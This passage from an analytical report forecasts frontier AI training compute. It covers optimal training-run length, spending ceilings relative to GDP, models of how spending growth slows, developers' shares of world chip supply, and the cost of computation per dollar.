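Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training time across 38 frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. It credits longer runs with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. At recent rates of 1.4× for duration and 5× for compute, the contribution is closer to a fifth. Adding chips contributed more, accounting for 40% of the growth for the ten largest models and 48% for the five largest in Epoch AI's breakdown. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in compute would drop from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

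They probably will stop, because better chips and algorithms arrive while a long run is under way. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget that must finish a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time to train, and starting later means better chips. If the run lasts L years, then

**compute by the deadline = budget × yearly FLOP per dollar at the start × L**

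FLOP per dollar improves at a continuous rate g, so chips available L years before the deadline offer e^(−gL) times the FLOP per dollar of those available at the deadline. With a fixed budget, compute by the deadline is therefore proportional to L × e^(−gL).

Suppose the developer delays the start of an L-year run by a small amount of time d while keeping the same deadline. It loses a fraction d/L of its training time, but its chips are better by a fraction g × d, where g is the yearly rate of hardware improvement. When L is greater than 1/g, the gain is larger than the loss, so starting later delivers more compute by the deadline. When L is less than 1/g, starting earlier delivers more. The run that delivers the most compute therefore lasts 1/g years.

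Better algorithms strengthen the case for waiting, because a run mostly keeps the training recipe it started with. Their growth rate is added to that of hardware:

**best length = 1 / (hardware growth rate + algorithmic growth rate)**

Sevilla and colleagues calculated a best training length of 3.6 years from hardware progress alone, at a rate of 0.28 a year. Adding an early estimate of algorithmic progress, 0.54, cut this to 1.2 years. Epoch AI's update uses 1.35× a year for hardware and 3× for algorithms. The natural logarithms of these rates, 0.30 and 1.10, sum to 1.40, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If training time keeps growing at 1.4× a year, it will reach this length around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

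The optimum is fairly flat. With Epoch AI's rates, the formula gives these results for a fixed budget and deadline:

| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Longer runs stop helping at nine months, but a developer with a good reason to train for a year would lose only about 6%, so some may go past that point. Two-year runs look very unattractive.

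The result is most sensitive to how much algorithmic progress a developer must commit to at the start. Developers can often apply new post-training methods to a model that has finished pre-training, so these methods give them little reason to delay. If developers had to commit to only half the progress at the start, the best training-run length would rise to about 14 months.

The best length for a training run also depends on whether a developer can spend a growing budget during the run. If it can buy chips only at the start, it gains by waiting for a larger budget, and the best length is 6.5 months with the original 2022 inputs. If it can add chips during the run, it can still use money that arrives later. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in 2026 and found a best length of 10.2 months with the same inputs. Epoch AI leaves budget growth out of its update because it thinks developers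 can add chips mid-run with some engineering effort.

Few developers have a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so the largest model released in any given quarter will usually come from a run close to the best length. They also expect real runs to be shorter than the formula's result, because hardware fails and companies avoid tying up money when the future is uncertain. Their model doesn't fit a developer that rents a small part of a cloud provider's capacity and could wait until near the deadline, then rent many more chips for a short time.

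### Counting duration twice

Multiplying amortised cost by FLOP per dollar gives training compute without a separate term for duration, because amortised cost already includes it. A developer that keeps the same chips busy for twice as long performs twice as many FLOP at about twice the amortised cost. Multiplying the 4.9× yearly growth in compute implied by costs and price-performance by the 1.4× yearly growth in training time therefore counts duration twice. The result is 6.9× a year, which makes the projection more than five times too high after five years.

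Duration should be included in a calculation that starts from the cluster's purchase price, because that price doesn't depend on how long the run lasts. Annual growth of 2.5× in purchase prices, 1.4× in FLOP per second per dollar and 1.4× in duration also multiplies to 4.9×. In a projection based on amortised cost, the nine-month limit should therefore slow the growth in spending. Once runs stop getting longer, the cost of a run would grow about 2.5× a year instead of 3.5×, unless developers bought chips faster.

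A related slip affects one of the 2022 estimates. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the growth rate of budgets by subtracting the rate for hardware from the rate for training compute (1.31), which left 1.03. That remainder includes growth in training time, which they judged to be small from a few data points. If training time was growing 1.4× a year, budgets were growing at a rate of about 0.69. Their estimate of the best training-run length, with better hardware and growing budgets but no algorithmic progress, would then be about 12 months instead of nine.

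### Training across several sites

If runs stop getting longer, developers can keep training compute growing as fast only by adding chips faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by using several clusters for one run. Google has trained its Gemini models across several sites. In the usual method, called data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange their proposed parameter changes so that every copy gets the same update before the next batch.

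The sites need fast connections because they exchange updates after every batch. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible.

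With a method like this, a developer's largest run is limited by its total stock of chips and how many of them it will take away from serving users and running experiments, rather than by the size of its largest data centre. Outside estimates based on a single site also become less reliable. Epoch AI based its estimate of GPT-4.5's cluster partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, so if OpenAI also used chips elsewhere, the run was larger than estimated and cost more than $400 million.

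## How much of the economy's output could be spent on training?

The cost of a training run cannot grow 3.5× a year for long. Grok 4's run cost an estimated $490 million in 2025, and at that growth rate a single run would cost more than the yearly output of the United States within about nine years. Models that project spending therefore include a spending ceiling, which is the maximum cost of one run. Modellers usually set it as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the yearly output of one country, or of gross world product (GWP), the yearly output of all countries. Cotra chose 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, the same share Carey had used two years earlier.

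### Megaprojects and company balance sheets

Cotra, whose reasoning Hadshar quotes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based this ceiling on two government megaprojects. She estimated that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP, spread over five years, and that the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years. She assumed that once spending reached the ceiling, it would grow only as fast as the economy, which she took to be 3% a year.

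Cotra's estimate for 2040 starts from what one company could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought such a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value to train a transformative model, which would add $100 billion to $500 billion to its cash. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. She guessed that one AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project by about 2040.

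Cotra guessed that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run, and settled on about $100 billion for that run. Spending would have to rise 100-fold in 15 years from her starting point of $1 billion in 2025. She described this as doubling about every two years, although it is closer to every 2.3 years.

The $100 billion is one point in a wide range. On Cotra's figures, cash and borrowing together come to between $150 billion and $600 billion. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, that leaves $15 billion to $300 billion for the run. OpenAI's 2024 accounts support the low end, because even without salaries, its research and development compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. Dividing by 10 leaves $15 billion to $60 billion, so a $100 billion run would need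 companies much richer than those of 2019.

Cotra estimates that a company could pay $100 billion, which is about 0.3% of current US GDP of about $30.5 trillion. It would be a smaller share of a larger economy in 2040, so her estimate is less than a third of her ceiling. To reach the ceiling, a developer would need much greater resources than she assumed for 2040, or a government would have to pay.

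### What the precedents measure

The percentages for Manhattan and Apollo add up several years of spending. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) instead gives the share of GDP in the peak year and applies that share to today's GDP.

| Project | Total, as a share of one year's GDP | Average per year | Peak year | Peak year's share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
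| Manhattan | 1.7% over 5 years | 0.34% | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo | 3.6% over 4 years | 0.9% | 0.8% | $244 billion |

An average cannot be higher than the peak, so the two Apollo figures must count different things or use different GDP data. They are still close enough to show that the comparison depends on whether it uses peak annual spending or total cost. A run that cost 1% of GDP within one year would take a larger share of output than either project did at its peak, but 1% of GDP is well below the total cost of either project.

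The choice between these comparisons depends on what the 1% pays for. Cotra based her prices on renting chips, at about $1 an hour for an Nvidia V100, so her ceiling covers the use of a cluster for one run. The Manhattan and Apollo totals include everything the government bought, so they are more comparable to the purchase price of the cluster. By Cottier and colleagues' method, a run on new chips uses up about 8% of that price if it lasts 90 days and a little over a fifth if it lasts nine months. If a developer bought a cluster for the same share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo programme, a run on it would cost between about 0.14% and 0.8% of GDP. A run costing 1% of GDP would need a cluster worth roughly 5% to 12% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion.

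Both precedents were also whole programmes, whereas the ceiling applies to a single training run. Dividing their totals by Cotra's own factor of 2 to 10 gives 0.17% to 1.8% of GDP for the final run. This correction overlaps with the previous one, because a developer could use the same cluster for experiments before the final run, so the two should not be multiplied. Each correction on its own puts 1% near or above the top of the range the precedents support.

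Berg and Ho describe a scenario in which a US government project pools private companies' chips and spends $244 billion a year for three years, a total of about 2.4% of one year's GDP. They assume that 80% of the money buys hardware. A 100-day run on all that hardware would use up at most about $50 billion of its value, less than 0.2% of GDP. A project on the scale of Apollo can therefore lead to a run that costs a small fraction of Cotra's ceiling.

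Public funding also complicates the comparison. Taxpayers paid for Manhattan and Apollo, and neither project had to earn its money back, while a company has to persuade lenders and shareholders that a training run will be profitable. A national AI project is at least under discussion in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support to study the physical limits, but do not predict such a project.

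Governments can also spend far more than 1% of GDP in a crisis. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a government takeover of frontier AI, notes that Congress approved spending of more than 10% of GDP within weeks in early 2020, as the pandemic spread. This shows that 1% is not a legal or political limit. It is weaker evidence about training runs, because much of the pandemic money replaced lost income for households and businesses, while a government trying to spend 10% of GDP on AI chips would have to get them from factories with limited output.

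### Ceilings in later models

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps the 1% cap but applies it to world output. Davidson says that in Cotra's projection, spending growth slows to 3% a year once a run costs about $200 billion. In his own model, spending keeps doubling about every three years until it reaches the higher cap. He argues that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output well before it can do every cognitive task, while investment in AI software and hardware was only in the tens of billions when he wrote. He therefore expects investment to grow quickly once investors recognize the potential.

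Davidson bases his estimate of how fast spending could grow on the recent growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. He does not model investors' decisions in detail. His spending ceiling rises with economic output, and its exact height has little effect on his results, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks usually arrives in his simulations before any run costs that much.

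Epoch AI's Direct Approach model treats the ceiling on spending for a single training run as uncertain. Each simulation draws a ceiling from a lognormal distribution with a median of about 0.14% of gross world product (GWP), which is $165 billion on the model's 2023 GWP of $117 trillion. 80% of the draws fall between 0.0137% and 1.46% of GWP, a range of more than 100-fold that Epoch AI calls tentative. Roughly one simulation in seven allows a run to cost more than 1% of GWP, and a little over a third allow at least 1% of US GDP. Epoch AI includes a ceiling because spending on runs grows faster than GWP, so a simple extrapolation eventually produces runs that cost many times the world's output.

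*GATE* replaces this kind of guess with a calculation. Its central assumption is that an imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment, including investment in chips, data centres and research, to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner increases spending on AI as long as the expected gain from automating more work justifies the consumption given up.

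In Epoch AI's GATE model, the share of output that goes to AI depends on beliefs about what AI will be able to do. The basic version gives the planner perfect foresight. One optional addition makes the planner uncertain about how much computation it takes to automate work, which Epoch AI expects to reduce investment. Another accounts for research whose benefits spread to people who did not pay for it, which leads to less investment than would be best for society. Real developers are uncertain and collect only part of the benefit, so GATE's basic version is a better guide to what spending might be worth to the world than to what one company would pay.

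### One per cent of what?

Percentages in this literature have different denominators, so the table converts the main figures to a common basis, using US GDP of $30.5 trillion and GWP of $117 trillion. The GWP figure is two years older than the US GDP figure, so the true shares of world output are slightly lower.

| Quantity | Dollars | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | $490 million | 0.0016% | 0.0004% |
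| Direct Approach ceiling, median | $165 billion | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| Apollo's peak-year share, applied today | $244 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Cotra's ceiling | $305 billion | 1% | 0.26% |
| Total AI capital expenditure, 2026 | about $1 trillion | about 3% | almost 1% |
| Davidson's ceiling | $1.2 trillion | 3.8% | 1% |

Confusing US GDP with gross world product changes the ceiling almost fourfold, which is about one year of growth in training costs at the recent rate. Confusing total AI capital expenditure (capex) with the cost of a run is a much larger error. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that capex on AI chips and data centres would approach an annualised $1 trillion that year. This is close to Davidson's ceiling, but it covers every company's purchases for every purpose, at full price instead of amortised cost. Training Grok 4 cost about one two-thousandth of that total.

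Company guidance points to similar totals. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion of planned capex for 2026 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The 2026 total is about 2.4% of US GDP, although it includes some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon has since raised its forecast to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet has raised its range to $195 billion to $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

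AI capex is now about four times as large, relative to US GDP, as NASA's budget was at the peak of Apollo. This slightly overstates the scale of the AI boom, because some of the spending happens outside the United States. Even so, private companies are already paying for a build-up that Cotra's precedents would suggest only a government could afford. No developer has shown that it can gather enough of that equipment for a single run at Cotra's ceiling, which would need a cluster worth between one and four years of global AI capex at the 2026 rate.

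Spending so far provides little evidence about the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, found that Cotra and Davidson were both close on how fast willingness to spend would grow, which supports the early part of their curves. The largest run with a published cost estimate still cost about 600 times less than Cotra's ceiling, so a ceiling ten times lower would have fitted spending so far equally well.

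### Why developers might spend more

The argument for a high ceiling is based on the value of human work. Davidson puts world GDP at about $100 trillion, about half of which goes to labour. He estimates that if AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, it could add about $10 trillion a year to output. A run costing 1% of world GDP, or $1 trillion, would equal about five weeks of that gain.

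No developer would receive the whole gain, however. One that collected 10% of it, or $1 trillion a year, would cover the cost of the run in a year. If the whole programme cost ten times as much as the final run, as OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests, covering it would take ten years, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then. The case for a trillion-dollar run therefore depends on how much of the value the developer can keep and how much it must spend besides the run. Competition between developers would lower the share they keep. Davidson also notes that the share of GDP paid for automated tasks tends to shrink after automation, although total output still rises.

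More capable AI would strengthen the argument, because automating half of all tasks is worth much more than automating a fifth. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar analyses, went further, arguing that AI that speeds up its own development or the whole economy might raise the ceiling arbitrarily high. Others cited competition among rich companies, or a national or international project, as reasons for a high ceiling. These arguments justify a high ceiling only in futures where AI already earns or clearly promises a great deal, but a fixed ceiling applies equally to futures where it does neither.

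### Why they might stop sooner

Other participants expected spending to stay very low. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. Their forecasts for 2050 implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million. GPT-4 probably exceeded the 2024 forecast when it came out in March 2023, and Grok 4 exceeded the 2050 forecast in 2025.

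Hadshar explains that many forecasters applied a modest multiplier to the cost of current runs, while those with higher forecasts worked from company budgets and past megaprojects. Some of the reasons for low forecasts have held up poorly. One team thought that training costs had settled at around $10 million, and another suggested that recent spending had been about status. Other reasons remain plausible. A run can only usefully last so long, which limits its cost. Developers may also build systems out of separately trained parts, so that total spending rises while each run stays small.

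Financing is a more direct limit. Epoch AI estimates that capex now takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the build-up. If their capex keeps growing faster than their profits, they will need to borrow or raise money from investors, who can lose patience. Cotra lowered her odds of a $1 billion run by 2025 after technology shares fell in 2022, and Alphabet's shares fell in July 2026 when it raised its spending plans. Companies can keep investing through such a fall, but it makes selling new shares a more expensive way to raise money.

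Chips also lose value quickly, so the revenue has to come soon. If 80% of $1 trillion in capex buys hardware, as Berg and Ho assume, and owners write it off evenly over four years, one year's purchases add $200 billion a year in depreciation. If capex stayed at $1 trillion, the yearly charge would reach $800 billion by the fourth year. The Manhattan and Apollo projects did not have to cover such a charge from sales.

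Developers' revenue is rising fast enough to make a sudden halt in spending growth less likely. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though Epoch AI doubts that it can keep growing at that pace. Developers also do not have to pay for all of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most resources probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other services, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media, which earn money whether or not a larger training run pays off.

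If investors refused to fund further growth in capital spending, the largest training runs would not stop growing at once. Epoch AI notes that the stock of chips can keep rising for years while capital spending stays flat, because owners add new chips faster than old ones wear out, and the new ones are better. A developer could also give a larger share of its chips to one run. By the time flat spending held back the largest run, revenue from existing systems would have given investors better evidence about whether to spend more.

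## How does fast spending growth give way to growth limited by the economy?

A spending ceiling limits how expensive a training run can become, but a forecaster also has to decide how spending approaches it. Spending could grow at full speed until it hits the ceiling, slow down gradually, or respond to what investors expect to earn. Forecasters who agree on the ceiling and on today's growth rate can still disagree by years about when growth slows.

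### Four ways to model the slowdown

The simplest rule lets spending grow by a constant factor until it meets the ceiling, and after that only as fast as the economy:

**spending after t years = the smaller of S₀ × g^t and c × Y₀ × (1 + r)^t**

Here S₀ is the cost of the largest run at the start, g is its yearly growth factor, c is the ceiling as a share of output, Y₀ is output at the start and r is the economy's growth rate. Davidson's model works roughly this way, except that it also calculates output, so the ceiling rises faster if AI speeds up the economy. If spending grows 3.5× a year and the economy grows 3%, the rule makes spending growth drop suddenly from 250% a year to 3% when spending reaches the ceiling.

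Cotra's logistic curve avoids the break. If L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate, then

**spending after t years = L / (1 + (L/S₀ − 1) × e^(−kt))**

When the ceiling rises with GDP, the same formula can describe spending as a share of GDP. By the time spending would reach the ceiling under the cut-off rule, the logistic curve is only about halfway there. It takes another 1.8 years to reach 90% of the ceiling if spending initially grew 3.5× a year, and about seven years if it initially doubled every two years.

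The Direct Approach model uses a related formula, in which S is the spending that the trend alone would give:

**spending = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))**

This formula puts spending about 5% below trend when the trend reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and at 63% of the ceiling when the trend reaches the ceiling. In this model the growth rate matters much more than the shape of the bend. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for yearly spending growth from 1.3–1.9× to 2.5–3.5×, because it decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of the very largest. Starting from the model's $61 million run in 2023, the trend would reach the median ceiling around 2040 at the middle of the old range and around 2030 at the middle of the new one.

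A forecaster can also leave out the ceiling and let the doubling time lengthen. If the doubling time starts at d₀ years and grows by m years every year, then

**spending after t years = S₀ × (1 + m × t/d₀)^(ln 2 / m)**

Suppose spending initially grows 3.5× a year, doubling every 6.6 months, and the doubling time lengthens by two months each year. Spending then rises about 46-fold in five years, compared with 525-fold at a constant 3.5×. Europe 2031, a forecast that builds on Dean's, projects a similar slowdown in the world's total AI compute. It puts growth at 3.4× a year historically, about 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031, which lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to about three years. The expected cause is a shortage in the chip supply chain, mainly of the machines that print the finest circuits.

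*GATE* has no fixed ceiling or preset slowdown, because its planner chooses how much to invest each year. Building quickly costs extra. To add an amount x to an existing stock K, the planner has to pay

**x + a × x² / (2K)**

where a is roughly the number of years over which the stock can double without serious extra cost. If a is one year, doubling the stock within a year costs 1.5 times K instead of K. Quadrupling it costs 7.5 times K instead of 3 times K, so the planner spreads large expansions over several years.

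*GATE* has an optional version in which the planner is uncertain how automation rises with compute. The planner starts with several possible curves, some of which level off before AI can do every task, and rules out those that conflict with the results of larger runs. In the basic version, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output, according to Epoch AI, which calls that result dubious.

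One can also estimate companies' expectations from their investment. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how large a productivity boom companies must expect to justify their spending. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter note that these firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. Their method infers what investors expect, which may be wrong.

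### When would spending reach the ceiling?

Cotra's inputs make a convenient example. The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the ceiling is 1% of US GDP, about $243 billion in 2020 dollars (her 1% is about $305 billion at today's GDP and prices). The ceiling grows 3% a year. Under the cut-off rule, spending reaches the ceiling after

**t = ln(243 / 1) / (ln g − ln 1.03) years**

The numerator is 5.49. If spending doubles every two years, g is 1.414 and the denominator is 0.317, so t is 17.3 years and spending reaches the ceiling in 2042. At the recent growth rate of 3.5× a year, the denominator is 1.223, so t is 4.5 years and spending reaches the ceiling in mid-2029.

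The height of the ceiling matters little when spending grows quickly. Tripling the ceiling adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the numerator of the same formula. If spending grows 3.5× a year, it reaches the ceiling 11 months later.

| How spending grows from $1 billion in 2025 | Reaches 1% of US GDP | Reaches 3% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 2042 | late 2045 |
| 3.5× a year | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
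| 3.5× a year at first, with the doubling time lengthening by two months each year | early 2035 | late 2039 |

In the last row, tripling the ceiling adds more than four years because spending is already growing slowly as it nears the ceiling. Whether governments or companies would spend more than 1% of GDP therefore matters much more if growth slows before spending reaches that level. Changing the starting point to Grok 4's $490 million, with the ceiling in today's dollars, pushes the mid-2029 date back by only about nine months.

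With price-performance improving 1.4× a year, physical compute grows 4.9× a year before spending reaches the ceiling and 1.44× a year afterward. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) makes a similar calculation from the purchase price of whole clusters. He estimates that the compute of frontier training systems grows 3.55× a year, and that growth would fall to about 1.4× once budgets stopped rising. By his estimates, training systems could become 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

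Nesov expects the slowdown earlier than the cut-off rule would suggest, because someone has to finance the whole cluster. On his trend, a frontier training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI is much more capable by then. The three-and-a-half-month run he assumes would use up only about 9% of the $140 billion system's value, or $13 billion. Clusters could therefore become too expensive to finance when a run still costs about 4% of Cotra's ceiling.

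Some readers of Nesov's article thought he overstated the slowdown. One expected expanding chip production and improving hardware to give growth of 1.56× a year, at which rate the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. Another pointed out that AI progress lags behind compute, so a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 might not become obvious in AI systems until 2031 or 2032.

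### Why growth could slow well before the ceiling

Epoch AI argues that spending growth will slow because each larger build-out takes longer. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion, so a system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch therefore thinks investors are more likely to expand about tenfold, deploy the resulting AI model and see what it earns before deciding on the next step.

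The lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, sets how quickly investors can take these steps. Epoch AI estimates it for each scale of investment by one developer:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
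| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Most of the longer lead times come from construction. Crusoe, a data-centre company, planned to expand its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of breaking ground. Meta expected a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts to take four to five years. A new chip factory takes about three years to build, and permits and planning can add more.

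Epoch AI concludes from the table that lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. When Epoch AI made the estimate, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves the date to around 2035.

That there will be a delay is more certain than its five-year length, which depends on how the extra time accumulates. At 2.2× a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding one year to the first tenfold step and two years to the second gives about 2033 for the trillion-dollar cluster, two years earlier than Epoch AI's date. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI says the increase could plausibly be four months per tenfold step instead of eight, and both figures are below the year it uses for the headline estimate.

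Spending looks very unlikely to reach the ceiling by mid-2029 because chip factories take years to build. A training run costing 1% of US GDP would need a cluster worth well over $1 trillion, several times the scale at which Epoch AI thinks the industry needs new chip factories. A factory planned in late 2026 would not reach full production until about 2031. To reach the ceiling by mid-2029, developers would have to rely on factories already under way and share their output with other chip buyers.

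The slowdown first affects a developer's total stock of chips. Epoch AI thinks training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another one to two years, because developers can give a larger share of their chips to training, though that leaves fewer for experiments.

This effect could be weaker for several reasons. Investors would not need to wait for a model's earnings if tests became good enough to predict them. Companies can start applying for permits before they have the money, and xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Governments could also pay to speed up construction. Spending has not yet slowed. Epoch AI based its estimate on OpenAI's spending growing about 2.2× a year, and OpenAI plans to triple its spending in 2026. That is only weak evidence against the argument, since a company can spend on capacity that others started planning and building years earlier.

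Epoch AI's published views on this are not fully consistent. Its *AI in 2030* argues that investment, chips and energy can keep growing until 2030, when the largest models would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. It lists supply bottlenecks and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend.

### When the leading developers run out of other people's chips

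A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. In the Epoch AI article on frontier developers' use of compute, Josh You estimates the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which an estimated 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

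| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 10–15% |
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | at least 6–8% |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | 4–6% |
| Google's and Meta's frontier AI divisions | not known directly | about 15% together |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI derives Anthropic's figure partly from an internal OpenAI memo. For Google and Meta, it assumes as a first guess that their frontier divisions use half of the companies' chips.

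OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. You illustrates what happens if this gap lasts. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute, their compute quadruples every year and the world's triples. Their share is then

**share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t**

This share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. It would reach 100% sooner if other frontier developers are growing just as fast, because five developers that started with 40% between them would hold the world's entire supply in a little over three years. Slower growth in the world's supply would also bring the limit forward. If supply grew 2.2× a year, the rate that Europe 2031 gives for today, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach 100% in less than three years.

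The leading developers cannot hold more than 100% of the world's chip supply, so their growth must eventually slow to the rate at which that supply grows. This will probably happen before they reach that limit, because cloud companies have already committed much of the supply in long-term contracts and some other users earn a lot from their chips.

The same reasoning applies to a single run, whose compute depends on two shares:

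**compute available for the run = world compute × developer's share × run's share of the developer's compute**

In 2024 OpenAI's largest run took about 6% of its compute spending, and at the end of 2025 the company had perhaps 12% of the world's compute. Together these figures imply that the largest run used under 1% of the world's supply. If one developer could eventually hold half of the world's compute and use 27% of it for one run, as in the *AI 2027* forecast, the largest run's share could rise about 19-fold, once. If the largest run grew 5× a year and the world's supply 3×, the share would reach that limit in almost six years. With supply growing 2.2× a year, it would take about three and a half.

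Total supply would then have to grow faster to keep the trend going. You calculates that sustaining 4× growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output. Europe 2031 instead expects growth in world compute to slow to 1.25× a year.

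### Could AI raise the ceiling by speeding up the economy?

The most important way spending could escape these limits is if AI makes the economy grow much faster. You concludes that continued 4× growth would be feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI considers this more plausible after working with GATE. Adding people to the workforce takes decades, but investors can add AI workers as fast as they can build chips. In GATE, the resulting growth comes quickly and holds up under many settings. The usual objection is the Baumol effect, in which tasks AI can't do hold back the whole economy because they take up a rising share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Epoch AI now thinks people overrate this effect.

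GATE is weaker evidence than this suggests. In every version of the model, including the one with uncertainty, more compute eventually lets AI do every task that people do. The model also does not explicitly include the years needed to build data centres and chip factories. It leaves out the possibility that AI research raises productivity in the rest of the economy, but this omission works in the other direction.

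Faster economic growth would also delay the slowdown only briefly. Suppose the economy grew 30% a year instead of the 3% Cotra assumes. In the example of a $1 billion run growing 3.5× a year, spending would reach 1% of GDP about a year later. After that, spending would grow 1.3× a year and physical compute about 1.8×, far below the recent 4.9×. Keeping the recent pace would require the economy to grow 3.5× a year or developers to spend an ever larger share of it.

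Developers would probably spend a larger share if AI were clearly delivering such growth, but they need the money before the growth arrives. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute governance, told Fortune (2024) that AI would have to be quite capable before anyone spent 1% of GDP on a single run. Revenue could provide both the money and evidence of AI's economic value. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates frontier companies' revenue, about $20 billion and growing 4.1× a year, and finds that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the world's annual output, so revenue growth must also slow unless AI transforms the economy first. Every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

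## How much computation does a dollar buy, and how far can that improve?

Once spending reaches its ceiling, nearly all further growth in physical compute must come from cheaper computation. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many FLOP a dollar buys today and how quickly that number rises. Published figures for both differ, mostly because they measure different things.

### One chip, step by step

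Nvidia's H100 makes a good example because its price, speed and power use are all public or well estimated. Epoch AI puts its price at $26,000 in 2025, down from $30,000 in 2023, and its peak speed is 9.89e14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose it works for four years at 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range for large runs:

**9.89e14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.26e8 seconds ≈ 5e22 FLOP**

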